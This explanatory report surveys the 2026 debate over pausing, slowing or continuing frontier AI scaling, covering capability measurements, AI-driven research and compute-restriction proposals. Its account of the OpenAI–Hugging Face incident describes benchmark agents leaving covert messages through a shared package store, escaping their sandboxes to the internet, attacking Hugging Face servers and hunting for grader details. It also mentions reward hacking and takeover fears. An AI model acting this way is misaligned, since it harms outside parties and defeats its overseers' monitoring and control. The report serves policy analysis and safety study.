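# Deciding whether to pause, slow or continue frontier AI scaling

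## How frontier AI is scaled and why its pace is in question

A frontier model is an AI model whose general capability is at or near the highest reached so far. Today's frontier models are large language models, which take in text, images or computer output and produce text, code and commands. Many work as "agents", carrying out long tasks on their own by running software, reading the results and choosing a next step. Scaling means making such models more capable with more computing power, data and research, including research that AI does. In 2026 some leaders of the companies that build these models began to argue in public that scaling should slow down.

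A few organizations matter most to that decision. OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it, Anthropic makes the Claude models, and Google makes Gemini. DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance are among the leading developers in China, which trails the United States. METR, a nonprofit, measures what frontier models can do and sometimes sends staff into the companies to investigate. The US government can restrict who uses a model. Goldstein reports in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* that in June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut foreign nationals off from its two newest models. The European Union regulates general-purpose models under its AI Act.

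### From pretraining to release

Training a new model starts with pretraining, the largest stage. The model is a network of adjustable numbers called weights, often hundreds of billions of them. Thousands of specialized chips adjust the weights over weeks or months until the model can predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing and code. The pretrained model contains a great deal of knowledge but does not reliably do what a user asks.

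Much of a model's usefulness comes from reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, such as fixing a bug or solving a mathematics problem, a grader scores each attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. A well-known weakness is that a model can learn to get a high score without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking.

Developers test models during and after training to find out what they can do, how they behave and which safeguards they need. Some tests run with fewer safeguards than customers get, to show the full extent of a model's abilities. Staff also use new models inside the company to write code and run experiments, often well before the public sees them. When the company finally releases a model, it may offer access through an app or a paid interface, which it can switch off later, or publish the weights,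 which it can't take back once people have downloaded them.

Not every model goes through all of these stages. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) discloses that in May and June 2026 the company began reinforcement learning on several research models it never meant to release. The order is also less strict than it sounds, since a model already in internal use may be writing the code that trains its successor.

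### What drives progress

More computing power allows bigger models and longer training runs, and lets researchers try more ideas at once. Better algorithms get more capability out of the same chips. Famous advances, such as the Transformer network design used in current frontier models, arrive years apart. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, describe most progress in between as scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. Models also need data, which means text and code for pretraining, and tasks with graders that are hard to fool for reinforcement learning.

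AI systems now do part of the research too. As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's main codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer there merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Anthropic's repeated tests are more informative. One asks a model to speed up a program that trains a small AI model, while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 achieved about a 3-fold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4-fold.

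Models are weaker at deciding what to try. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which one of its researchers had taken a detour, and asked models for a better next step. A judging model, which could see how each session turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time. On another 127 moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

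Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building more capable successors with little or no human work. Anthropic's June 2026 account reserves the term for a system that designs its own successor autonomously, which has not happened. Others apply it to the feedback loop already under way. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports an "automated research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at OpenAI still set the research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy.

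How much all this speeds up a company depends heavily on the work that AI has not taken over. The arithmetic is known as Amdahl's law. If AI does a share p of the work s times faster, the whole goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If AI makes half of the work ten times as fast, the work as a whole becomes 1.8 times as fast, and if it does the same for nine-tenths of the work, the whole becomes 5.3 times as fast. The work that still depends on people therefore greatly limits the overall speed-up, and Anthropic has already run into one such limit, the time people need to review code. Even so, METR estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before.

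### How fast models are improving

The best-known measure of the pace is METR's time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. METR assembles tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most of them pays skilled professionals to do the work against the clock. An AI agent then attempts each task several times. METR fits a curve to the results, which can be written as

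p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance that the agent succeeds, t is the time the task takes a person, and β sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is h: when t equals h, the agent succeeds half the time. Take β = 1 and a horizon of four hours. The agent then succeeds at 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks.

The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take a person, though it is often mistaken for the length of time an agent can run unattended. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person would. Success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon does not mean a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes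 to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are for a capable newcomer who lacks the background knowledge of someone already on the project.

In 2025 METR estimated that the time horizon of AI models, meaning the length of the tasks they can complete, was doubling about every seven months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) now puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The best public models reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, compared with about an hour in March 2025. In a year, the horizon would grow a little over threefold at the slower rate and tenfold at the faster one. At the faster rate, a six-month delay would postpone a roughly threefold increase.

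The estimated growth rate of AI time horizons is less sensitive to errors in the human timings than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in those timings included. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the timings could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The choice of tasks affects the doubling time more. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Equal proportional increases in the horizon also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of two minutes and of 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so going from three minutes to 30 was much easier than going from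 30 minutes to five hours.

A bigger dispute is over how well the trend reflects ordinary work. METR's main suite consists of self-contained tasks that a computer can grade, the kind on which reinforcement learning is strongest. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the measured acceleration in AI capabilities is concentrated in programming and mathematics, possibly for the same reason. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that agents inside OpenAI completed 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the systems that run finished models. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) used such company data to argue that the horizon charts mislead. Naam calculated that, at 80% success, horizons extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times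 longer than those on real work at OpenAI and 41 times longer than those at Google.

METR has begun to test models' judgment directly by asking them to design new evaluations of AI. Its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Newer models were, however, "borderline above the bar" on such tasks, while those of a year earlier were clearly below it. The 3.6-month figure is therefore strong evidence about well-specified work with checkable answers, but much weaker evidence about how soon AI could run a research program.

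### Why the question became urgent in 2026

Proposals to pause AI date back at least to 2023. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thought they made little sense then, because people could learn little about the dangers of stronger models from the weak ones of the day. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons why he changed his mind, both of which recur in most public calls for a slowdown. First, AI is playing a growing part in building the next generation of AI, and safety work could fall behind. Second, in the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident of July 2026, a group of AI agents attacked systems that were not part of their assigned task.

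The trouble began when OpenAI tested tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a collection of 898 problems in which an agent must exploit a software flaw and retrieve a string of data, called a "flag", as proof. The agents ran in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers with no intended access to the internet or to one another. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the problems, and some of those were impossible. Most of the trouble came from an internal model that rarely gave up. Its agents discovered that they could leave each other messages in a shared store of software packages, and then that they could reach the internet through it.

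*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents used this message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Some 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents used exposed credentials and previously unknown software flaws to run commands on its servers and obtain a limited amount of private data. They were mostly looking for information about the grader. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the flags, but in their written reasoning they assumed that the grader would also check how they got them. OpenAI's version did not check this. A few agents read the board and declined to take part.

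OpenAI's security monitoring raised the alarm on July 19, eight days after the attack began, although one of its teams had noticed message-board activity in late May. Wijk and colleagues, two from METR and one from the safety group Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and had to use often unreliable AI agents for much of the reading. The broad course of events is well documented, but the team's more detailed counts are estimates.

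People draw different lessons from the incident. OpenAI found that the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the public ChatGPT's instructions and tools. OpenAI's monitors of models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, but they were not running on these tests. This suggests that OpenAI failed to apply protections it already had. OpenAI nonetheless called the incident a "warning shot", and by late August it had slowed its frontier development, as Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reported. Amodei worries that a similar swarm with greater abilities could take over the entire internet within six to 12 months. His forecast assumes both that capabilities keep accelerating and that safeguards do not catch up.

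### What exactly would stop

A company can stop training a model, stop using it internally or stop releasing it, though public debate often treats "stopping AI" as one act. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from release in April 2026, but its own staff were already using the model. In a March poll of 130 research employees, the median respondent estimated that it let them produce about four times as much as they would have without AI, though Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. Withholding a model can thus protect the public from its misuse while the company still uses it to speed up research on the next one.

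OpenAI quarantined the weights of the main model in the Hugging Face incident, stopping its internal use. Separately, it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. This training pause was partial. Smaller runs continued while the largest planned run stayed on hold, and customers kept their existing products. A ban on releases would not have prevented the incident, because the agents' misconduct started in training and grew in testing, and the model was never going to be released to the public. A ban on training still leaves existing models in use, including for research.

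A pause is a temporary stop to a defined activity, such as OpenAI's stop to reinforcement learning. A moratorium is a stop imposed on, or asked of, a whole industry. In 2023, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter used the word "pause", but under these definitions it asked for a moratorium.

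A conditional pause begins or ends when a stated condition is met. Anthropic offered a loose version in June 2026, when it wrote that it would expect to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. At the time, no system existed to verify whether they had.

Pacing slows the arrival of new capability levels while development continues. A company that could release a markedly stronger model every four months might take eight, and use the extra four months for testing and safeguards. Amodei uses the word this way, to mean that companies keep training models but take the time to make each one safe, and that outside evaluators confirm they have.

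## Calls to stop, to pause on conditions, to slow down or to carry on

Public argument over the pace of AI has settled into four positions: a moratorium, a conditional pause, a slowdown, and carrying on with no deliberate slowdown. The people who hold them disagree about how dangerous the next models will be, but their disagreements about how long safety work will take and whether anyone could get rivals to stop often matter more. Some people campaign for a milder position than the one they prefer because they think it is achievable.

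### A moratorium

In March 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a training pause of at least six months. The letter urged governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not quickly agree to stop. According to Longterm Wiki's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, it warned of dangers including AI-generated propaganda, extreme automation of jobs and a society-wide loss of control. The laboratories were to use the pause to agree on safety protocols that outside experts would audit. The letter set no specific test for ending the pause.

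The leading companies did not stop but sped up, investing vast sums in infrastructure. Elon Musk, one of the letter's best-known signatories, founded the AI company xAI the same year. Governments took more interest in AI, and Britain hosted an AI safety summit that autumn, but ChatGPT had already made AI a political subject, so it is hard to tell how much the letter added.

PauseAI, an international campaign group, wants to halt frontier development globally "until we know how to do it safely and under democratic control", according to its *Theory of Change*. It does not expect companies or countries to risk their competitive advantage with a long pause if others carry on, so it wants a treaty signed by every member of the United Nations and a new agency similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency. The group cites as precedents the treaties on blinding laser weapons and on CFCs, the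 chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. These are only partly encouraging, because industry had substitutes for CFCs and blinding lasers were worth little to the armies that gave them up, whereas frontier AI is worth a great deal to the companies and states that have it.

The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 has a narrower target. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that could outthink people at nearly every cognitive task. The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* gives two conditions for lifting the ban: broad scientific consensus that developers will proceed "safely and controllably" and strong public buy-in. The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* reported that more than 1,000 experts and public figures signed at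 the outset, including the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Tens of thousands had signed by the end of the year.

A ban on superintelligence would in principle allow models much better than today's. But nobody knows in advance which training run would produce a superintelligent one, so a cautious enforcer would have to stop developers well short of it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, accepts this. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, MIRI's Aaron Scher presented a global treaty to halt development early. Scher argues that a superintelligence built anywhere would threaten people everywhere, and that learning to build one safely may take a long time. If American companies instead race ahead of China for a while, Scher argues, they might have only a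 couple of months to solve every safety problem.

Supporters of a moratorium also argue that stopping by mistake would be easier to undo than continuing by mistake. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, calls the stakes of regulating AI too much "minuscule" next to those of regulating it too little. Grace also thinks a society that stopped AI would be unlikely to leave it stopped for very long, since people don't forget about something that useful. Grace compares refusing to stop for fear of never restarting to being on fire and not wanting anyone to put it out in case you can never get warm again. Nuclear power is a counterexample, since public opposition has held it back for decades in several countries. The argument also depends on the size of the risk. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% would readily accept losing a few years, while someone who puts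 it at one in a million would care far more about the cures and economic growth that a long ban would postpone.

### A pause with conditions

Most proposals for a conditional pause would require one when an agreed sign of danger appears. Much of the case for such a pause comes from a 2023 debate among people working on AI safety, when the best-known pause proposal set GPT-4 as the limit. One alternative was to test whether a model could copy itself to other computers and keep itself running. If the model could do, say, 80% of the necessary subtasks with 80% reliability, its developer would have to stop making it more capable until there was sufficient evidence that the danger would not arise.

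Supporters of a conditional pause expected it to be more useful than an immediate stop, because researchers would have stronger models to study. They also thought that clearer evidence of danger would make people willing to stop for longer. Companies could accept the rule without giving up anything they were already doing. Supporters conceded that a flat limit is easier to explain and harder to game, and that a badly chosen test could trigger the pause too late.

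Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and married to Anthropic's president, supported conditional pauses as a compromise. He estimated a 10% to 90% risk of a world run by misaligned AI (AI with aims that conflict with people's) if companies developed very advanced AI soon and on something like the current path. If the world had shared this view, he would have favored pausing everything at once, including work on better algorithms and production of the chips used in large training runs. Developers could then have moved forward in small steps, pausing between them, possibly for decades.

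Karnofsky worried about a partial pause. If a law stopped large training runs while chips and algorithms kept improving, lifting the law could set off much faster progress than before the pause. Karnofsky still guessed, with very low confidence, that an American moratorium with broad public support would be good, but that a pause by executive order would be bad because the next administration might well cancel it.

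Karnofsky's compromise was for companies to write conditional pauses into their own safety policies. Anthropic did so, but retreated when the condition began to constrain it. It had promised never to train a system unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate, and dropped that commitment in February 2026, as Nolan (2026) recounts in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said that stopping alone while competitors continued "wouldn't actually help anyone".

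By June, Anthropic had made pausing conditional on what its rivals did. It wrote that a meaningful pause would require several well-resourced laboratories at or near the frontier, in several countries, to stop under the same conditions, and that each would have to be able to verify that the others had stopped. Somebody would also have to specify what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who adjudicates, and Anthropic left all three open. It acknowledged that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos and that a company that quietly carried on could take the lead. It cited the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union as an example of successful verification, but added that such arrangements had taken decades to build and that "we don't have that long".

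A pause can also start immediately, with a condition for ending it. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) describes a pause that a single company would begin and then call off if others failed to follow. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026), who works at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible while the United States tries very hard to negotiate an international slowdown with China. Development would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed set on racing, and then as slowly as possible without losing.

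### Slowing down

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to back international work on technical and political ways to control the pace of automated AI development. They argued that the world may need such tools and doesn't have them, but they did not yet ask anyone to slow down. The signatories include Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Shane Legg of Google DeepMind, and Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence.

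The request was modest enough that people with quite different views could sign it. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the race to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote that humanity must slow it to survive. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because the statement would help make it common knowledge that coordination may be needed. Sutskever warned that a bad implementation could make things worse. The signatures are good evidence that many insiders want the option of slowing down, but not of how many would use it today.

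Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also became more open to slowing down after the Hugging Face incident. He told a podcast that the industry might have to "pace the rate of AI development" so that society has time to adapt to each new level of capability, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The dilemma in the headline is that the companies might all be better off if they all slowed down, but each has a reason to keep going whatever the others do.

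In September, Amodei proposed a plan with three steps, though he does not insist on their order. First, each frontier company would give a team of embedded evaluators lasting access, much like an employee's, to check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic immediately committed to this step. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments because some of that coordination is legally difficult. Third, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

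The plan has no end date. Amodei thinks that developers could greatly reduce the risk by spending even an extra year or two on alignment research (making AI systems reliably do what people intend) before models reach critical levels of capability. If they coordinate, companies would not lose their commercial advantage, nor the United States its lead. Pacing is attractive mainly because the people who would have to agree to it would have to give up the least.

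By November the plan had grown to include an outline for legislation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great and that safe AI is possible. This seems to conflict with Anthropic's June statement that having the option of a temporary pause would be good for the world. The two are compatible if Amodei means a pause under today's conditions, with no way to check on rivals.

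Supporters of a moratorium consider all this far too little. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, imagines a car doing 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Amodei would slow to about 50, and Häggström would stop. In November, Anthropic promised, as an experiment, not to use a new frontier model for capabilities research in its first 14 days, and Häggström revised Amodei's speed from 50 to 85. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei merely asserts that good practice can make the risks very small. The fog comparison, in turn, assumes that driving on tells you nothing about where the edge is. Amodei believes that researchers learn a great deal by studying each new model, so the dispute is essentially about what they could do with more time.

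### What extra time is good for

Amodei objected to a pause in 2023 on the grounds that nobody had a good use for the extra time. Models then could not act coherently as agents or carry out significant deception, cheating or cyberattacks, so studying their alignment would have been like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. Amodei writes that today's models are "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

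This argument has a lot of merit. Hundreds of agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, and nobody could have studied that kind of cooperation in 2023, when no model was capable of it. Some people made much the same argument at the time, and it was one of the main reasons for preferring a conditional pause, which would come later and give researchers better models to study.

Those who favored an earlier pause could answer that there was already useful work to do. Karnofsky thought in 2023 that researchers could learn a huge amount from the models they had, and much of the other work needed no advanced model. Securing a company's computers well enough to prevent the theft of model weights could take years, and so could negotiating a treaty. Talks on nuclear arms control have taken years to start and several more to finish, and climate treaties can take a decade just to convene. The open letter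 suggested using the six months for a set of safety protocols with independent auditors. Three years later, Amodei's first step was to put independent evaluators inside the companies, and Anthropic was lamenting that nobody had built a system to verify a pause, though people could have started on both in 2023.

The slow projects could also have started without a pause. A pause would have given them more time to finish by delaying the models of 2026. The length of that delay depends on how much lost time companies would have made up afterwards. If they had stopped large training runs for six months while chips and algorithms kept improving, and had then made up half of the lost time, the models would have arrived three months late. If they had made up all of it, there would have been no delay, and capabilities would have climbed more steeply during the catch-up. Amodei is therefore right about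 experiments on strong models but too sweeping about everything else, and a six-month pause would probably have delayed the models by less than six months.

The same reasoning can justify waiting even now. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, would prefer a global pause lasting decades. If that proves impossible, Alexander wants safety-minded companies to keep their joint lead and use it at the last possible moment for alignment research with AI systems on the brink of superintelligence. A six-month lead can be used only once, and a month's work with such systems might achieve more than a month's work with today's. The plan is dangerous, as Alexander acknowledges. The most informative models to study are also the most dangerous to run, and somebody would have to recognize the last moment when it came.

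Lifland doubts that a year or two of slowdown would be enough, whenever it came. He thinks researchers are not that close to knowing, with high confidence, how to align a superintelligent system, even with AI helping in the research, and that getting the risk very low will take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that. The United States might find a good part of the time Amodei thinks alignment needs by slowing down within its lead, but the time Lifland thinks it needs can probably come only from an agreement with China. Both plans depend on how long the research will take, which nobody can reliably estimate.

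### Carrying on

Amodei describes the drawbacks of delay as well as any opponent of a slowdown. Amodei's father died of a disease a few years before a cure arrived, and Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If that is even roughly right, a year's delay would mean a great many preventable deaths. People who want to carry on would treat AI much like other new technologies, which companies release, watch for harm, fix, and withdraw if necessary. The Hugging Face incident fits this approach fairly well, since the damage was small and OpenAI learned from it. But the approach works only if people can recover from the first really serious failure, and supporters of the other positions doubt that they could.

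Some researchers think that warnings of a serious failure rest on an exaggerated idea of where AI is heading. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that Anthropic's figures on AI-written code suggest the technology is helpful but not "a great leap" (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*). Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, wrote that the big companies were jumping on a "hype train". Yann LeCun, while running AI research at Meta, likened the debate about existential risk to "worrying about turbojet safety in 1920" (quoted in *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty*).

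LeCun's comparison is much less convincing now that AI agents have broken into a company that nobody told them to attack. Giansiracusa and Riedl made their comments in June 2026, before METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they used to. That estimate is evidence against the idea that AI's help with research makes little difference, but it doesn't show that progress will run away. Anthropic says the trend could stall if research judgment doesn't improve with scale or if chips and electricity run short, though it considers this unlikely and hasn't yet seen any of its measures level off.

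Prominent officials have questioned the motives of people who warn about AI. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, mocked Anthropic for comparing AI to nuclear weapons and then racing ahead anyway. "You want the government to save us from... you," Sacks wrote, in a post quoted by Outlook Business' *Anthropic says AI can build itself, asks rivals to slow down*. Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher at New York University, also thought that Anthropic had no real wish to pause and was thinking of its stock market listing. The timing invites suspicion, since the company had filed confidential papers for the listing only days before, at a valuation of $965 billion. Anthropic's motives are a good reason to ask whether it would keep its word, but they have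 little bearing on whether a slowdown is wise. Hinton and Bengio also support a slowdown, and they have no such listing planned.

The objection that a slowdown cannot work is harder to dismiss. Anthropic concedes that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it only let the least cautious developers catch up. Giansiracusa gave a slowdown "zero chance", even leaving China aside, because "Elon Musk would never slow down". That estimate was too low, given that OpenAI had slowed its frontier development by late August. In September both Musk and Altman said they agreed with Amodei. Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, had already called Anthropic's proposal less far-fetched than it would have seemed not long before. But it is easy to agree in public, and a temporary slowdown at one company falls far short of several rivals stopping together.

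### The four positions compared

| Position | What would change | When it would end | Who holds it | Main argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium | Training beyond GPT-4 stops (2023 letter); a ban on superintelligence (2025 statement); all frontier development stops (PauseAI) | After at least six months (2023); with scientific consensus and public buy-in (2025); when development is safe and under democratic control (PauseAI) | Signatories of the letter and statement, PauseAI, MIRI | The world can make up for a needless delay but might not recover from a loss of control |
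| Conditional pause | Frontier development stops after a warning sign or an agreement with rivals, or stops now on a trial basis | When developers show that the danger is under control, or if rivals refuse to stop | Karnofsky (2023), Anthropic (June 2026), Irving, Lifland | More people can accept it, and a later pause leaves better models to study |
| Pacing | Training continues, but new capability levels arrive more slowly | No fixed end; the pace depends on safety work keeping up | Amodei, Altman, some signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* | It buys time for safety while keeping most of the benefits and the American lead |
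| Carrying on | No deliberate slowdown; companies fix problems as they appear | Does not apply | Giansiracusa, LeCun, Trump | Delay postpones cures and growth, and rivals would not stop anyway |

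## Choosing what to restrict and for how long

Anyone who wants to slow AI development has to choose something to limit, such as training runs, the computers researchers use or the AI models that help them. The choice can matter more than how long the limit lasts. By one set of estimates, delaying a single pretraining run by six weeks postpones dangerous AI by two or three days. Keeping every new model out of research for its first two weeks postpones the full automation of AI research by about two weeks.

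Both estimates come from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group where Lifland works. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* offered the US government a first set of options in August 2026, and members of the group published a more detailed plan in November. Their figures rest on a simulation, the AI Futures Model, which rates an AI system by the "effective" computing power behind it:

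E = C × S

C is the computing power that has gone into training, and S is software efficiency, or how much capability developers get from each unit of it. Software efficiency grows at a rate of

R / S^b

where R is research effort and b sets how quickly further improvements get harder to find. Research effort combines computing power for experiments with labor, both human and AI. Better AI therefore means more research effort, which means better software and better AI again. A restriction can act on the training, the experiments or the AI labor, and the simulation gives the dates at which AI would then reach various milestones.

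### Halting large training runs

A ban on training runs above a certain size is easy to explain and lets customers keep the products they have. But it does not restrict most research, and developing new algorithms takes little computing power. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) estimates that developing the Transformer took about 4 × 10^19 operations. A ban on runs above 10^25 operations would still permit a single run 250,000 times that size. FlashAttention, a 2022 method for running Transformers faster, took about 15 times as many operations to develop as the Transformer, still far below that limit.

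Companies could therefore save better methods for the end of the ban, which would cause the rebound Karnofsky feared. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) calls these unused methods a "software overhang" and warns that China could steal them in the meantime.

Anthropic has tried a mild version of such a halt. To improve its security and alignment work, it delayed the start of pretraining for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January. The rest of its research continues (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January*, 2026). Lifland's median estimate is that this will delay dangerous capabilities by two to three days, though he thinks that figure is slightly too low.

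Delaying a training run by six weeks gains so little time because research continues in the meantime. Anthropic's staff and its existing models can keep improving algorithms, preparing data and running experiments, and the training run then starts with everything they have learned. The new model arrives late but is better than it would have been. The company permanently loses only the extra help the model would have given its researchers during those six weeks. If the model would have made their research 6% faster than the previous model does, to take an illustrative figure, the loss is 6% of 42 days, or about two and a half days. The loss stays small unless a single new model speeds up research enormously. With a 50% speedup, for example, it would be three weeks.

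The estimate also covers only the pretraining delay. According to Rojas (2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*), Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical employees from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference (running finished models) to alignment projects. That should slow its capabilities research a little too.

A halt on frontier training gains far more time if it also covers research. Irving allows for a company to stop only its frontier training runs, or to stop small-scale capabilities research too. The AI Futures Project suggests a blunt way to enforce the wider halt: require companies to use their computing power only to serve outside customers and leave the rest idle. This would make frontier training impossible, though companies could still stockpile training data and find ways to run existing models more cheaply. The group sees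 this as a stopgap until the government has rules under which training can resume. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, thinks even a temporary halt would be a blunder if it meant resuming later from a worse position.

### Capping capabilities research

The group's November plan would instead cap the share of a company's computing power that goes to capabilities research. In a worked example from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), a company uses 64% of its computing power for capabilities research, 19% for customers and 4% for other research. A 15% cap would cut the computing power for capabilities research by more than three-quarters and free the difference for customers and safety work. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that such a cap, starting in January 2027, would delay the "intelligence explosion" (very rapid progress driven by AI improving AI)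 by a year. They are not very confident in any one detail of the plan. They also think a year would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover, so they want governments to use that year to negotiate something more durable.

The cap works better than a ban on large runs because it squeezes training, experiments and AI labor together. A simple formula gives a feel for the size of the effect. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, borrows it from Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face incident:

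software progress ∝ L^0.55 × K^0.45

where L is research labor and K is computing power for research. Going from 64% to 15% divides K by about 4.3. If labor stayed the same, software progress would be 1.9 times slower. But AI labor runs on the same computers, and if all labor fell in proportion, progress would be 4.3 times slower. A company with human researchers would end up somewhere in between.

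A weakness of the cap is that it is a percentage, so a company that buys more chips may do more research. Once the company's total computing power has grown 4.3-fold, 15% of the new total equals 64% of the old one. A constant cap therefore lowers the starting point and slows growth, but it doesn't hold research at a fixed level.

Capabilities research is also hard to define. Larsen and Dean count any computing that improves capabilities, even if it also serves safety. This includes experiments on algorithms and data, generating and filtering training data, the training itself, and any AI models a company runs internally to help with these. They admit there are many edge cases. A company could label capabilities work as something else, or do it on computers its auditors never see. In a longer version of the plan, Dean and Larsen argue that thorough auditing could limit the error to about 6%,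 even if companies tried hard to cheat. If that means six percentage points of a company's total, a declared 15% could be 21%, which is 40% more research than the rule allows. Leicht thinks that limits on inputs are popular because they are easy to measure and agree to, but that companies could game them fairly easily.

### Reserving computing power for customers and safety

In August the AI Futures Project had approached the same goal by setting minimum shares for the uses it wants to encourage. Companies might have to use at least 70% of their computing power to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that they publish. That leaves at most 5% for capabilities research. The group's simulation assumes that the safety work would advance capabilities as much as another 5% would, so the effective share is about 10%. It also assumes that the rule takes effect when AI has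 fully automated software engineering.

The publication requirement is meant to make the safety share easier to enforce. Much research improves both safety and capabilities, and a regulator who knows less than the company will struggle to separate the two. A company that has to publish the results and most of the code has little reason to slip capabilities work into the safety share, because it would pay for all of the work and its competitors would benefit. But companies may keep their best algorithms out of the safety experiments to avoid leaking them, which would make the experiments less relevant to frontier models. The group therefore suggests starting with a safety share of about 5%, small enough that it wouldn't matter much if all of it went to capabilities, and moving to 25% if the arrangement works.

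The customer share also has a loophole. An outside firm could rent a model, use it to produce training data and sell that data to the model's developer. Developers could also train on records of their customers' conversations. The proposal would forbid both practices.

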